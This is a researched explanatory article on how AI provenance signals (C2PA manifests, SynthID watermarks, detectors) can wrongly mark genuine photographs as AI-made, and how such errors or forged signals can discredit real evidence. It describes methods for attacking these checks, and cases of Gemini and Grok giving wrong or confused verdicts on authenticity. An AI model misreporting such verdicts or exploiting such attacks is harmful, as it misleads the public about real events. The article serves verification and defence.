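# False signs of AI origin and their use to discredit genuine evidence

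## What do provenance signals say about a file, and how can they be wrong?

A provenance signal is anything attached to, hidden in or computed from a digital file that people take as showing where the file came from. A machine-origin signal points to AI as the file's maker or editor. AI companies, camera makers and news organisations have built such signals mainly to help the public tell synthetic pictures and recordings from real ones. But the signals are sometimes wrong, and someone incriminated by a genuine recording could use a false machine-origin signal to discredit it.

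In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical case that they consider feasible. Someone uses an AI image tool to make one trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool hides its usual mark in the pixels and attaches a signed note that AI altered part of the picture. A checking website that reads only the hidden mark then displays the photograph as AI-generated or modified. No software has failed and nobody has forged anything, yet a picture of a real event now has an AI label. This is a false attribution, meaning that people assign content to a source that did not make it.

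### Metadata and signed records

Plain metadata is the weakest signal. It consists of text fields inside the file, such as the Exif fields where a camera records its model and the time of the shot. Nobody signs these fields, so anyone can rewrite them. A field that names an AI program shows little more than that some person or program wrote those words there. An empty field shows nothing, since some social media sites strip metadata from uploads.

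A C2PA manifest is signed metadata. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the standard. Microsoft helped found the coalition in 2021, and Google and OpenAI both sit on its steering committee. Consumer products show the manifest's information under the name Content Credentials. C2PA (2025) describes three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature. The camera or program first writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. Two are compulsory. One lists what happened to the file ("created", "edited", "published"), and the other holds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any of them change. The program then gathers the assertions into a claim. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, it signs the claim with a secret key on behalf of whoever is responsible for the record. Later edits can add further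 records, each listing the earlier version as an "ingredient". A prompt typed into an AI system can also be an ingredient.

A program checks a manifest by recomputing the hash, comparing it with the stored one and testing the signature. It also has to establish who signed, because a signature alone shows only that the holder of some key made it. The signer therefore needs a certificate, of the type browsers use to recognise websites, in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it accepts, and since 2025 it has run a conformance programme that vets both the authorities and the products that sign. The certificate records how secure the signing product is. If someone steals a key, the authority can revoke the certificate. C2PA recommends that each manifest include evidence that its certificate was still valid at the time of signing, but an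 offline device can't fetch that evidence until later.

When all of these checks pass, the reader knows that the file is unchanged since it was signed and that the named signer made the attached statements. C2PA acknowledges that its credentials don't show whether those statements are true. If a company adds a record to an old photograph falsely stating that AI made it, the signature will still be valid. Young and colleagues worry most about records signed on personal computers, whose owners can modify any program they run, including the signing program. They expect such signing to produce errors, including genuine content marked as synthetic.

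A missing manifest doesn't show where a file came from, since most files never had one and taking a screenshot is enough to lose it. An invalid manifest isn't evidence of fakery either. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the help page for the company's public checker, lists several innocent causes: an editor may have changed the file without updating the manifest, the manifest may follow a version of the standard that the checker doesn't support, or the app that wrote it may have had a bug.

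### Watermarks

A watermark sits in the content itself, as a hidden pattern in the pixels, sound or wording that a matching detector can read. Google's is called SynthID. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe the version for pictures, which uses a pair of programs that Google DeepMind trained for the purpose. The encoder f takes an image x and returns a copy, f(x), with faint changes. The decoder g takes any image and judges whether the mark is there. In its simplest form, training looks for the pair that minimises the expected value of

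ℓ(g(f(x)), +1) + ℓ(g(x), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer and d measures how different two images look to a person. The term with g(f(x)) penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the term with g(x) penalises it for detecting one in a clean image. The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. A fuller version also applies everyday alterations, such as compression, during training so that the mark survives them.

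The x in this formula does not have to come from an AI. SynthID adds its mark after the image exists, and the encoder works on any image. To measure how well the mark holds up, Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard research collection of mostly ordinary photographs. A SynthID mark therefore shows only that an image has passed through the encoder. Inferring that the image came from AI depends on Google and its partners running the encoder only on their AI tools' output.

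The decoder's raw output is a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a mark. Gowal and colleagues favour a comparison with a reference set of n images that carry no mark. If m of them score at least as high as the image under test, then

p = (m + 1) / (n + 1)

If none of 9,999 reference images scores as high as the image being checked, p is one in 10,000. If the checker reports a mark only when p is at or below a small threshold α, it will wrongly flag at most a share α of clean images. A corresponding test against marked images limits the misses, and the checker can decline to answer when the two tests are inconclusive. The guarantee holds only for images like those in the reference set, so it doesn't cover an image that someone has altered on purpose to set off the detector. Gowal and colleagues say that training against the worst such cases "remains largely unsolved".

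For ordinary images, the published error rates are low. SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, found 99.98% of the marks after a range of common alterations, at a setting that gave false alarms on about 0.1% of clean images. That was the benchmark's setting, and the live service may use a different one. Even with a low error rate, false alarms can make up a substantial share of positive results when marked images are rare. Suppose people check 10,000 pictures, of which 100 carry a mark. At those rates, the detector would find practically all of the 100 and also flag about 10 of the 9,900 clean ones, so roughly one positive result in eleven would be false.

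A positive reading therefore makes it likely that a particular company's AI tools handled the image. It doesn't show how much of the image they made, since Google tells users that a mark can mean all of it or part of it. Google overstates what a missing mark shows. Its help page says that no SynthID mark means Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but Google concedes on the same page that the mark can become undetectable after many alterations and that a small edit may never carry a readable one. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and now uses SynthID too, is more careful. Its help page says that an image from its tools can show no signal if something stripped the metadata or degraded the watermark, if the image came from an unsupported source, or if it predates the signals.

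### Fingerprints and AI detectors

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's content, which a checker compares with a database of codes for known files. The hash in a C2PA manifest changes with any alteration, but the fingerprints that companies use to trace media stay the same when someone shrinks a picture or saves it in another format. An AI company can store fingerprints of what it generates and look up a suspicious image later.

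A match shows only that the image closely resembles something in the database. Two different pictures can share a code, and Gowal and colleagues note that false matches increase as the database grows. Young and colleagues want a person to review possible matches for this reason. If there is no match, the file may never have been in that database.

AI detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from many examples what tends to distinguish AI output from camera output and then score a new file. They work without a planted mark or a stored copy. A positive result is an estimate that the file looks like the AI examples. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's own detectors might be right about 95% of the time or more if the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. Off-the-shelf detectors do much worse, with accuracy below 70% on hard test sets in research that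 Young and colleagues cite.

If 100 of the same 10,000 pictures are synthetic, a detector that misclassifies 5% of synthetic pictures and 5% of genuine ones will flag 95 synthetic pictures and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flags are wrong. A negative result is also poor evidence of authenticity, because detectors have to keep catching up with new generators and do badly on pictures that AI has changed only in part.

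Young and colleagues argue that as detectors improve, people trust them more, so the errors that remain paradoxically do more damage. They are mainly concerned with fakes that detectors miss, but the reasoning applies equally to a genuine video that a respected detector flags as AI-generated.

### Who reads the signals now

Google introduced SynthID in 2023 and tested a detector with journalists and other media professionals. *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) then announced a check that anyone can use in Google's chatbot, Gemini. The check started with images in November 2025. It now also accepts video and audio, reads Content Credentials, and allows each user about ten checks per file type per day.

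In May 2026 Google (2026) announced that both kinds of check would come to its search engine and its Chrome browser. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reported that the SynthID check was already live in Search and due in Chrome within weeks. The chip maker Nvidia had adopted the SynthID watermark in 2025, and OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs were now adopting it too. Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*, reported that Google had by then watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio.

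OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API would carry SynthID watermarks alongside C2PA manifests from 19 May. It had first added the manifests to images in 2024. It extended the watermark to audio on 31 July, and on 5 October it announced that it was expanding its provenance work to text in the EU.

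OpenAI also runs its own checker, which is easy to confuse with Google's. Both companies use SynthID watermarks, but each company's checker recognises only that company's marks. Gemini will therefore find no SynthID mark in a picture from ChatGPT, although it may still find the picture's Content Credentials if they have survived. Someone who has read that "ChatGPT uses SynthID" could easily conclude from the missing mark that the picture is not AI-generated.

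OpenAI says on its help page that a hit means its tools generated the image. On the page where people upload files, it claims only to find signs that its tools "processed" the file. "Processed" is the safer word, because people also use ChatGPT to edit genuine photographs they took.

Signals from cameras are spreading more slowly. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some recent Nikon, Leica and Canon models can attach a C2PA manifest when they take a picture. Most genuine photographs still have no signed record to counter a claim that AI made them.

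Fact-checkers have begun to rely on Google's SynthID watermark. In the summer of 2026, a picture that appeared to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in distress in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it and declared it AI-generated. TNW reported in *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* that the mark had survived repeated screenshots. Each correct detection like this gives the public more reason to believe a positive result, including a false one.

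### Errors in both directions

Misattribution can make AI content pass for genuine or genuine content pass for AI. Young and colleagues call a deliberate attempt to cause either error a reversal attack. *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, Microsoft's shorter summary of their work, classes these attacks as "sociotechnical" because they exploit how people understand the tools as well as how the tools work.

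The full report also sorts attacks on manifests, watermarks and fingerprints into three broad categories:

- Misattribution: an attacker adds or changes a signal, or alters the content, so that the file seems to come from someone who did not make it, or so that genuine material seems synthetic or the reverse.
- Removal: an attacker strips a signal or alters the content until it no longer matches. People usually discuss this as a way to hide AI content, but it can also cost a genuine photograph its camera's signed record, which may be the best defence it has.
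- Denial of service: an attacker overloads or disables the checking service, perhaps just before a disinformation campaign in which timing matters.

Making an AI picture pass as a photograph takes more work than making a genuine photograph look AI-generated. In the report's example of the former, the attacker has to remove the machine-origin signals and then sign with a stolen certificate, and the plan can fail if someone reports the theft and the certificate is revoked. The trivial edit described earlier requires no stolen key or forgery. It is also easier to expose, at least where the checker shows the whole manifest. Young and colleagues sketch a display with a thumbnail of the original photograph and an outline around the edited region, which would let a viewer see at once that the change was trivial.

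### Five ways a genuine file comes to look machine-made

Someone may have forged the signal, in which case the file contains a readable machine-origin signal although no AI made the content. Visible labels are the easiest to fake, since anyone can paste a logo onto a picture. Hidden watermarks are harder to fake, and Young and colleagues rate transferring them between files as difficult but possible.

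A true signal of AI use may still mislead, for example when the edit was trivial. Such edits need not be malicious, as some photo apps apply AI touch-ups automatically, without the owner realising. An AI-enhanced copy, a version of a genuine image that an AI tool has sharpened or enlarged by inventing detail, may also mislead. A checker that flags the copy is correct, but people may apply its verdict to the original as well. Young and colleagues describe a deliberate variant, in which someone has an AI system closely imitate a genuine picture, then uses the correct AI verdict on the imitation to dispute the real picture.

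Watermark detectors occasionally raise false alarms, different files can share a fingerprint, and AI detectors misjudge genuine files, sometimes often. Chatbots add another complication. When Google launched the check in Gemini, Kohli and Richardson explained that the chatbot looks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to compose the reply. A user who asks whether a picture is AI-generated may therefore get a watermark result, the chatbot's own judgment, or both, and a screenshot of the answer may not show which.

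Somebody may fabricate the analysis by circulating a screenshot of a detector's verdict, a coloured "heat map" or an expert-sounding report with no working test behind it. The file need not contain any signal at all. Young and colleagues warn that a person who controls the computer on which a check runs can also change the result before anyone sees it. Running the check on the same file on a different machine should expose either deception, so long as other people have the file and can use the tool. It will not expose a forged watermark or a misleading edit, because the second result will match the first.

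Somebody may also simply assert that the file is fake, without any analysis. What they stand to gain is usually called the liar's dividend, a term from *Deep Fakes* by the American legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019). Their survey of harms mostly concerns fakes that people believe, but it ends with a different harm, in which someone lies to deny the truth. A person implicated by a genuine recording could respond with doctored footage, which Chesney and Citron consider risky because someone may expose it, or could call the genuine recording a deepfake. That second response becomes more credible as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, so the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public". They argue that the liar also benefits from falling trust in the news media and from people's habit of accepting whatever fits their existing beliefs.

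This was a prediction about how audiences would behave, and Chesney and Citron had no experiment to test it. They also wrote before the public could check files for watermarks. In 2019 a politician who dismissed a genuine recording as a deepfake could appeal only to a general sense that deepfakes were possible. Today the same politician may be able to cite a result from a named company's checker, without having forged a watermark or caused an error, because a false alarm found by someone else is enough. Chesney and Citron doubted that systems for authenticating content would be much use until the dominant platforms built them in. Google is now building them into its search engine and browser, which gives honest photographers somewhere to show a signed record but also means far more people will see a false AI reading.

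## How do genuine recordings get flagged as AI-made by accident?

Several of the best-documented cases began when someone used an AI tool to sharpen a real picture, such as a blurry photograph or a frame of phone video from a big news event, and posted the result. If the tool belongs to Google or OpenAI, the sharpened copy will usually carry a watermark, so anyone who checks it will correctly find that AI was used, even though the scene really happened.

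### The pilot in Kuwait

The United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran hit back at Israel and across the Gulf. Soon afterwards, a photograph spread online, and some media outlets published it. It showed a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man, apparently moments after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick (2026) report in *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP ran the picture through detection tools and found a SynthID watermark.

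Some people checked no further. *Fact Check*, an article on the online news site MEAWW, declared the image fake because of the watermark Gemini had reported and the missing fingers. The article also cited Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called the photo fake for the same two reasons. Grok's answer did mention real videos of locals helping the pilots, but it opened with the word "fake".

AFP found a video of the same scene that had been circulating since 2 March, and satellite imagery confirmed the location. The scene also fitted reports from that day that Kuwait had shot down three US warplanes by mistake. AFP then found an earlier copy of the photograph on Telegram. It was identical to the sharp one except that it was blurry and showed none of the detail in the pilot's face. AI verification tools rated the blurry copy as real.

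The detection tools' result on the blurry copy is the weakest evidence here. Detectors make mistakes, and a watermark may not survive heavy blurring, so in principle someone could blur an AI picture and present it as the original. The video and the satellite match are much harder to explain away. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick are suitably careful, writing that the situation appears genuine and that the blurry picture may have been the starting point for the sharp one.

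In a Snopes fact check, *Fake image of man in Kuwait confronting crashed US fighter pilot*, Christensen (2026) found the same watermark and acknowledged that someone might have enhanced an existing image. Snopes calls such images fake even when they derive from authentic ones. That rule is defensible for images, since software made up the pilot's face in this one. But many people read only the headline, and they could easily conclude from it that the confrontation itself was fake.

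*Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examined an aerial picture of wrecked, burning buildings from the following month. Full Fact concluded that the picture did not show what its caption claimed. But Iran had attacked a base in Kuwait a few days earlier, and CBS News had reported 15 injured Americans.

So proving that AI altered a copy of a picture does not prove that the event never happened. A person would also have to show that the copy was not made from an unaltered picture and that no other evidence supports the event. In the pilot's case, there was both an unaltered picture and other evidence. The attack on the air base was real even though the picture of it was fake.

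The same point can be put in terms of probability. A watermark counts against an event only to the extent that marked pictures are more common for invented events than for real ones:

odds that the event is real, given the mark = odds before the check × P(mark | real) / P(mark | invented)

Suppose, for illustration, that a viral picture of an invented event has a 60% chance of carrying a mark, and a viral picture of a real event that nobody photographed well has a 30% chance, because people often sharpen blurry pictures. Finding the mark then halves the odds that the event happened. If a video and a satellite match had already put those odds at 20 to 1, they fall to 10 to 1, so the event still very probably happened.

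### What enhancement invents

Enhanced copies can still mislead. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick also describe a dramatic picture of a blaze near Erbil airport in Iraq, after Iranian strikes on 1 March. SynthID detection showed that someone had used Google's AI. The original showed the same scene with a far smaller fire, a smaller column of smoke and duller colours. A sceptic could rightly have said that the enhanced picture exaggerated the fire, but would have been wrong to conclude that there was no fire.

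In Minneapolis, AI enhancement invented details that bore on the facts in dispute. Federal immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse, on 24 January 2026. Bystanders filmed it, and news organisations verified the videos, but the crucial moment was blurry. Someone enhanced a frame with AI, and people shared the result thousands of times.

Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the picture with the video. The general shapes matched, but in the picture the kneeling agent had no head or hands, a leg had merged into a gun on the ground, and the sole of a boot in the corner looked like a jagged rock or a block of muddy ice. Former Sky News presenter Kay Burley was among those who shared the image. When someone replied that AI had generated it, she drew a distinction between a "photo" and an "image".

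Pretti was holding a phone in the original frame, but according to Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick, some people wrongly saw a weapon in the enhanced version. This mattered because Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had reportedly said that agents shot Pretti for "brandishing" a gun, while local authorities said the agents had already taken his legally registered firearm from him. CP24's *Here’s how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) reported, from an interview with Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat, that users also tried to match an official photograph of the confiscated weapon to the blurry footage by enhancing the footage with AI. The tools produced a crisp, detailed weapon that did not match the one in the photograph.

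After a masked agent killed Renee Good in an earlier shooting in the city on 7 January, people asked AI tools to remove the mask from a picture of him. Fiorella told CP24 that the software had no way to determine what the man looked like, so it generated a plausible face. That face helped convince some users that the agent was Steve Grove, publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, and they began to target him. Court documents later identified the agent as someone else.

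Such pictures are awkward to correct. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out in an interview for the Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) that the Pretti image mixes something real with hallucinated elements. If someone responds to it with "This is fake", others may think they are siding with the federal agents, when they only mean that AI altered the image. "AI sharpened this frame from a real video" would be a better reply, but it needs a link to the video, which a watermark checker doesn't supply.

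### Photographs with small edits

People also add AI signals to their own photographs when they edit them for reasons other than reconstructing missing detail. Google Photos has watermarked pictures edited with one of its generative features since February 2025, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). A family photograph with a new sky can therefore carry the same watermark as a picture generated entirely by Google's AI.

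In 2024, before public watermark checkers existed, Meta began putting a "Made with AI" label on Facebook and Instagram posts, relying partly on metadata that editing programs had written into the files. Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta accepted that minor edits had triggered it, and in July 2024 changed the wording to "AI info". The metadata was often accurate, since an AI-assisted tool had been used on the file, but the original label implied that AI had made the whole picture.

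Politicians' pictures are a particularly sensitive case. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* examined a photograph that John Swinney, leader of the Scottish National Party, had shared from a press call in Edinburgh. The writing on the signs was garbled, whereas agency photographs of a very similar scene showed clear writing and a darker billboard. Full Fact asked whether the party had used AI. The party did not answer directly, but said that it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people in it were "100% real". That may well be true, but a viewer who noticed the garbled text had good grounds for suspicion, and the edit could easily have led them to doubt a real event.

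### Three answers about one picture

In all of these cases the AI reading was accurate or close to it, but people concluded too much from it. Tools also give wrong readings. It is often hard to tell where an error arose with Google's SynthID watermark, because for most of 2026 the public could reach its decoder only through other Google products, chiefly the Gemini chatbot. Gemini has to pass the right file to the decoder, collect the right result and put it into words, and Kohli and Richardson acknowledged that it also adds reasoning of its own. A fault at any of those steps looks to the user like a fault in the watermark.

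The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes a case that nobody has fully explained. On 22 January, Noem posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later, the White House posted a picture of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong was in tears. The Intercept's journalists gave Gemini the White House picture, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's picture. Gemini answered that SynthID results showed Google's AI had probably made or modified the first two, and that Noem's appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story reporting these results.

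Google then told the journalists that it could not reproduce the result and asked them to try again. This time Gemini's response did not mention SynthID, even though the journalists had asked for it by name. It called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic. On a third attempt less than an hour later, Gemini responded that, according to SynthID, Google's AI had not made the image, though another company's might have.

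The picture was certainly doctored, so this is not a case of a genuine photograph being falsely labelled as AI-made. Levy Armstrong was not crying, according to her lawyer, who was at the scene, and the White House replied only that "the memes will continue". Gemini's second answer was wrong, and because its description fits Noem's picture, Gemini may have mixed up the files. The first and third answers disagreed about the watermark, so one of them must have been wrong, but The Intercept could not independently determine which. If the White House used another company's tool, the first answer reached the right conclusion from a watermark that did not exist. Google's spokesperson said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy, and later said she had nothing to offer.

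### The test at Lead Stories

A better test came from the fact-checking site Lead Stories in July 2026. Schenk explains in *Warning* that Gemini had given contradictory answers about a single video during a routine check. He then ran an experiment with files whose origin he knew. Gemini made a picture of a confused-looking robot and animated it into a short video. Schenk compared these with a phone photograph of a confused-looking fact-checker and a short clip of the same man.

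He opened four separate chats with Gemini, uploaded a different file to each, and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. He then repeated the question with a second file in each chat, using an AI-made file if the first was real and a real one if the first was AI-made. Gemini repeated its first verdict in all four chats. It reported a watermark in the real photograph when the AI-made robot came first, and no watermark in the robot when the photograph came first.

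| First file in the chat | Second file | Gemini's verdict on the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI image | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI image | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |

Four chats is a small number, but only the order of the files changed between them, so the watermark itself can't account for the difference. Colleagues at Lead Stories reproduced the pattern with other files, even when the first was an image and the second a video. Each time, Gemini briefly displayed a graphic indicating that it was contacting a verification tool, so users had good reason to think it had checked the new file. Schenk suspected that Gemini was mixing up results between calling the detector and reporting back, and advised people to start a new chat for every file.

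Google wrote to him on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and his own tests appeared to confirm it. The fix did not correct the verdicts people had already received. Careful users would have been among the worst affected, because if they first tested the tool on a known AI image, it was guaranteed to flag the genuine picture they checked next.

*Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's standalone detector became available to everyone on 7 October, so people no longer need to go through a chatbot to use it. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the tool after the investigation.

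Politicians' denials are not proof, as the Scottish billboard suggests, and a press officer may not know what an editing app did to a picture. Full Fact's description of the images as "apparently real" seems about right. Still, Google is unlikely to have changed its detector if it thought all five readings were correct. This is probably the best evidence so far that false positives on ordinary photographs continued after the July fix.

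### One photographer's report

The German journalist and photographer Georg Berg believes he found a fault in the watermark detector itself. His *Novel Vulnerability Report* (Berg, 2026), sent to Google on 11 February, describes one picture of elderly men in traditional Swiss dress. He took it with a Canon camera as a raw file, which holds unprocessed sensor data. In Adobe Lightroom he adjusted the exposure and brought out the men with masking, which confines an edit to part of the frame. He says he used no generative tools. The exported file carried a valid C2PA manifest recording his edits. Gemini nevertheless attributed "most or all" of the image to Google's AI, a stronger claim than Google's own definition of a SynthID hit, which is that its AI made "all or part" of an image.

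Berg argues that precise masking leaves statistical oddities in the pixels, which SynthID wrongly flags as AI-made. He concludes that the more professionally a photographer works, the greater the risk of a false label. heise online's *Google's AI Blunder and Fresh Blood for MFT* (2026) repeated his explanation as fact.

There are reasons to doubt that masking was responsible. SynthID's decoder checks for a planted pattern and, unlike an AI detector, does not measure whether pixels look natural. An unusual image could still score above the decoder's threshold by chance, but a single photograph can't show that masking was the cause. Berg also used Gemini's analysis of what had gone wrong, and a chatbot's explanation of its answer is poor evidence of what the decoder did.

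Another possibility is that Gemini detected a watermark in an AI variant of the photograph and attributed it to the original. Berg writes in *The original disappears* that he came across the problem while using Gemini to generate such variants. This explanation assumes that Gemini could already confuse files within a chat in February, and nobody has shown that it did so here. Checking the exported file in the standalone detector, with and without the masking, would help settle the question.

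Google did not address any of this. Berg says its AI vulnerability programme replied one minute after he submitted the report with "Won't Fix (Intended Behaviour)", adding that this was among the most common issues people reported. He reads this as an admission that many photographers have had the same trouble and that Google accepts it. But he also notes that the reply used standard wording and mentioned irrelevant categories such as safety bypasses, and both he and heise online suspect it was automated. An automated reply to a whole class of complaints is weak evidence about this photograph. Berg's one false reading is worth taking seriously, but its cause has not been established.

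### How often AI detectors flag real photographs

AI detectors make more errors than watermark decoders. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard took 15 authentic pictures related to the Iran war from credible sources and made two AI-edited versions of each. The light edit improved the lighting and blurred the background. The heavy edit changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike. NewsGuard ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five detectors and counted an image as flagged for AI if it scored 50% or more.

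| Detector | Real photographs flagged, of 15 | Light edits flagged | Heavy edits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 (40%) | 93% | 80% |
| ZeroGPT | 3 (20%) | 80% | 93% |
| AI or Not | 1 (7%) | 87% | 100% |
| Hive | 0 | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0 | 27% | 33% |

Hive's result for heavy edits is uncertain because the audit gives both a count of nine, which is 60%, and a rate of 73%.

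Across all five tools, 13% of the verdicts on untouched photographs were false alarms. The two detectors with no false alarms also missed more heavy edits than the others, so they may have avoided false alarms partly by rarely flagging anything. The test also included only 15 untouched photographs, and a detector that wrongly flags 18% of such pictures would still get all 15 right about one time in twenty.

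ZeroGPT's chief executive told Blachez and colleagues that compression, resizing, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can make a real image look synthetic, and that pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. ScamAI's co-founder said that low resolution can cause false positives. He also defended flagging light edits, saying that any AI filter leaves a trace and that the company counts the result as manipulated. By that definition, ScamAI's 93% is a success. A user who sees only an AI verdict can't tell which definition the company used.

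In March a light edit of this sort may have helped spread a rumour that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He had posted a video of himself in a café to show that he was alive, but users shared it with a Hive result that put the chance of AI at 96.9%. Blachez and colleagues think a filter had slightly blurred the background and triggered the verdict. Comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Running several detectors might not have helped, since at least one of the five disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 test images.

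Detectors for written documents can fail just as badly, sometimes for a particular group of people. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven of them on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, but they made far fewer errors on essays by American schoolchildren. Liang and colleagues traced the difference to vocabulary. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words. Those detectors are now old, so the 61% figure can't be used to judge current products. But a detector with a low average error rate can still have a high one for second-language writers, just as a detector that is accurate on ordinary snapshots may be less accurate on smoky, compressed pictures from a war.

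## Has anyone fabricated evidence of AI origin to discredit real images?

People have almost certainly fabricated evidence that real images were made by AI, though it is much harder to show that anyone did so knowingly. The errors described so far came from working tools whose readings were wrong or misunderstood. During the 2026 war with Iran, people also attacked genuine photographs with colourful, forensic-looking graphics that measured nothing relevant. Researchers at WITNESS, an organisation that defends audiovisual evidence of human rights abuses, documented two cases in detail. In the first, the graphics were probably invented, and in the second, somebody applied a real forensic technique to the wrong file.

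### The heatmaps of Niloofar Square

On 1 March 2026 a strike hit Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. Erfan Kouchari photographed the aftermath for the Student News Network, a state-affiliated Iranian outlet. The Parspix/Abaca wire service distributed his pictures, and foreign newspapers including The Guardian and The Telegraph published them.

An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted "heatmap overlays" of the photographs alongside output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and called the pictures "very likely all AI-generated images". *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that the overlays spread quickly as proof that the photographs were fake.

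A heatmap colours each part of an image according to some measurement, which in image forensics is usually how irregular that part looks. A map of a doctored picture might be bright over a pasted-in face and dark elsewhere. The two WITNESS researchers asked two specialists about the maps. Nikos Sarris, a senior researcher at the media verification group MeVer, said that the coloured areas didn't correspond to any meaningful flaws in the pictures. He added that detectors of AI-generated images typically judge an image as a whole, and that maps of particular areas are more typical of tools for detecting older kinds of manipulation, such as Photoshop edits.

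İlke Demir runs Cauth AI, a startup that works on tracing where content comes from. She believes AI generated the heatmaps themselves. Their legend read "Low / High / Map", so a reader couldn't tell what was low or high.

Sarris's point about detectors is generally true, but some do mark the regions they consider synthetic, and an odd-looking map could in principle come from an unfamiliar program. The meaningless legend is harder to explain if the maps are real. Still, both experts were judging by appearance, and anlen and Alimardani write only that the maps "appear to be fabricated".

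The chatbots' answers add very little evidence. Tal Hagin, an analyst in Israel who tracks misinformation about the Iran war, said that a chatbot's accuracy depends on its training data and on how someone phrases the question (Tuquero, 2026, *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*). Unless a chatbot has used a detector, its opinion of a photograph is not based on any measurement.

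Kouchari responded on Instagram on 2 March by posting pairs of his pictures, which he labelled "Original" and "Edited". Both versions show a young man, an elderly man and a girl in pyjamas in the same positions. The originals are flat and naturally lit, while the edited versions are heavily processed, which may be why some viewers found the accusation plausible. He wrote in the caption that even raw files and hundreds of other proofs would not convince these critics. The post received 615 likes before he deleted it. The pairs are fairly weak evidence on their own, because someone with an AI-generated picture could also make a duller version and call it the original.

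Photographs by a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, are much better evidence. He took them at the same scene seconds later from a different position, and they show different victims. To fake both sets, someone would have had to keep the place and the people consistent from two viewpoints and get Vakili to cooperate.

Vakili took his pictures separately from Kouchari, and anlen and Alimardani call them independent corroboration. However, both photographers were shooting for the same wire service, Abaca, which had also distributed fakes. Baig and Kietzmann (2026) of Deutsche Welle report that the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related pictures in early March after suspecting that AI had manipulated some of them. Der Spiegel, RTL Nieuws and Deutsche Welle found that they had published AI-generated or AI-manipulated pictures from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. Der Spiegel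 traced SalamPix's pictures through Abaca to other agencies' databases.

So The Guardian's publication of Kouchari's photographs is only weak evidence that they are real. Newsrooms routinely trust what agencies send them, and Deutsche Welle alone receives an average of 140,000 agency images a day. A viewer who knew about SalamPix could reasonably have wanted more evidence for any Abaca picture from Iran, but that doubt was no reason to believe the heatmaps. Baig and Kietzmann could point to specific faults in the SalamPix pictures, such as lettering in no known script and a gunman with two different feet. The heatmaps laid over Kouchari's photographs showed no such faults.

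Nobody has established whether the X user meant to deceive people. The user may instead have asked a chatbot for a heatmap and mistaken an invented picture for a measurement, which is easy to do. Demir's view that AI made the maps fits either explanation. The people best placed to describe the scene could hardly join the discussion, because Iran's authorities had cut internet connectivity to about 1% of its usual level.

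### The crowd photograph and error level analysis

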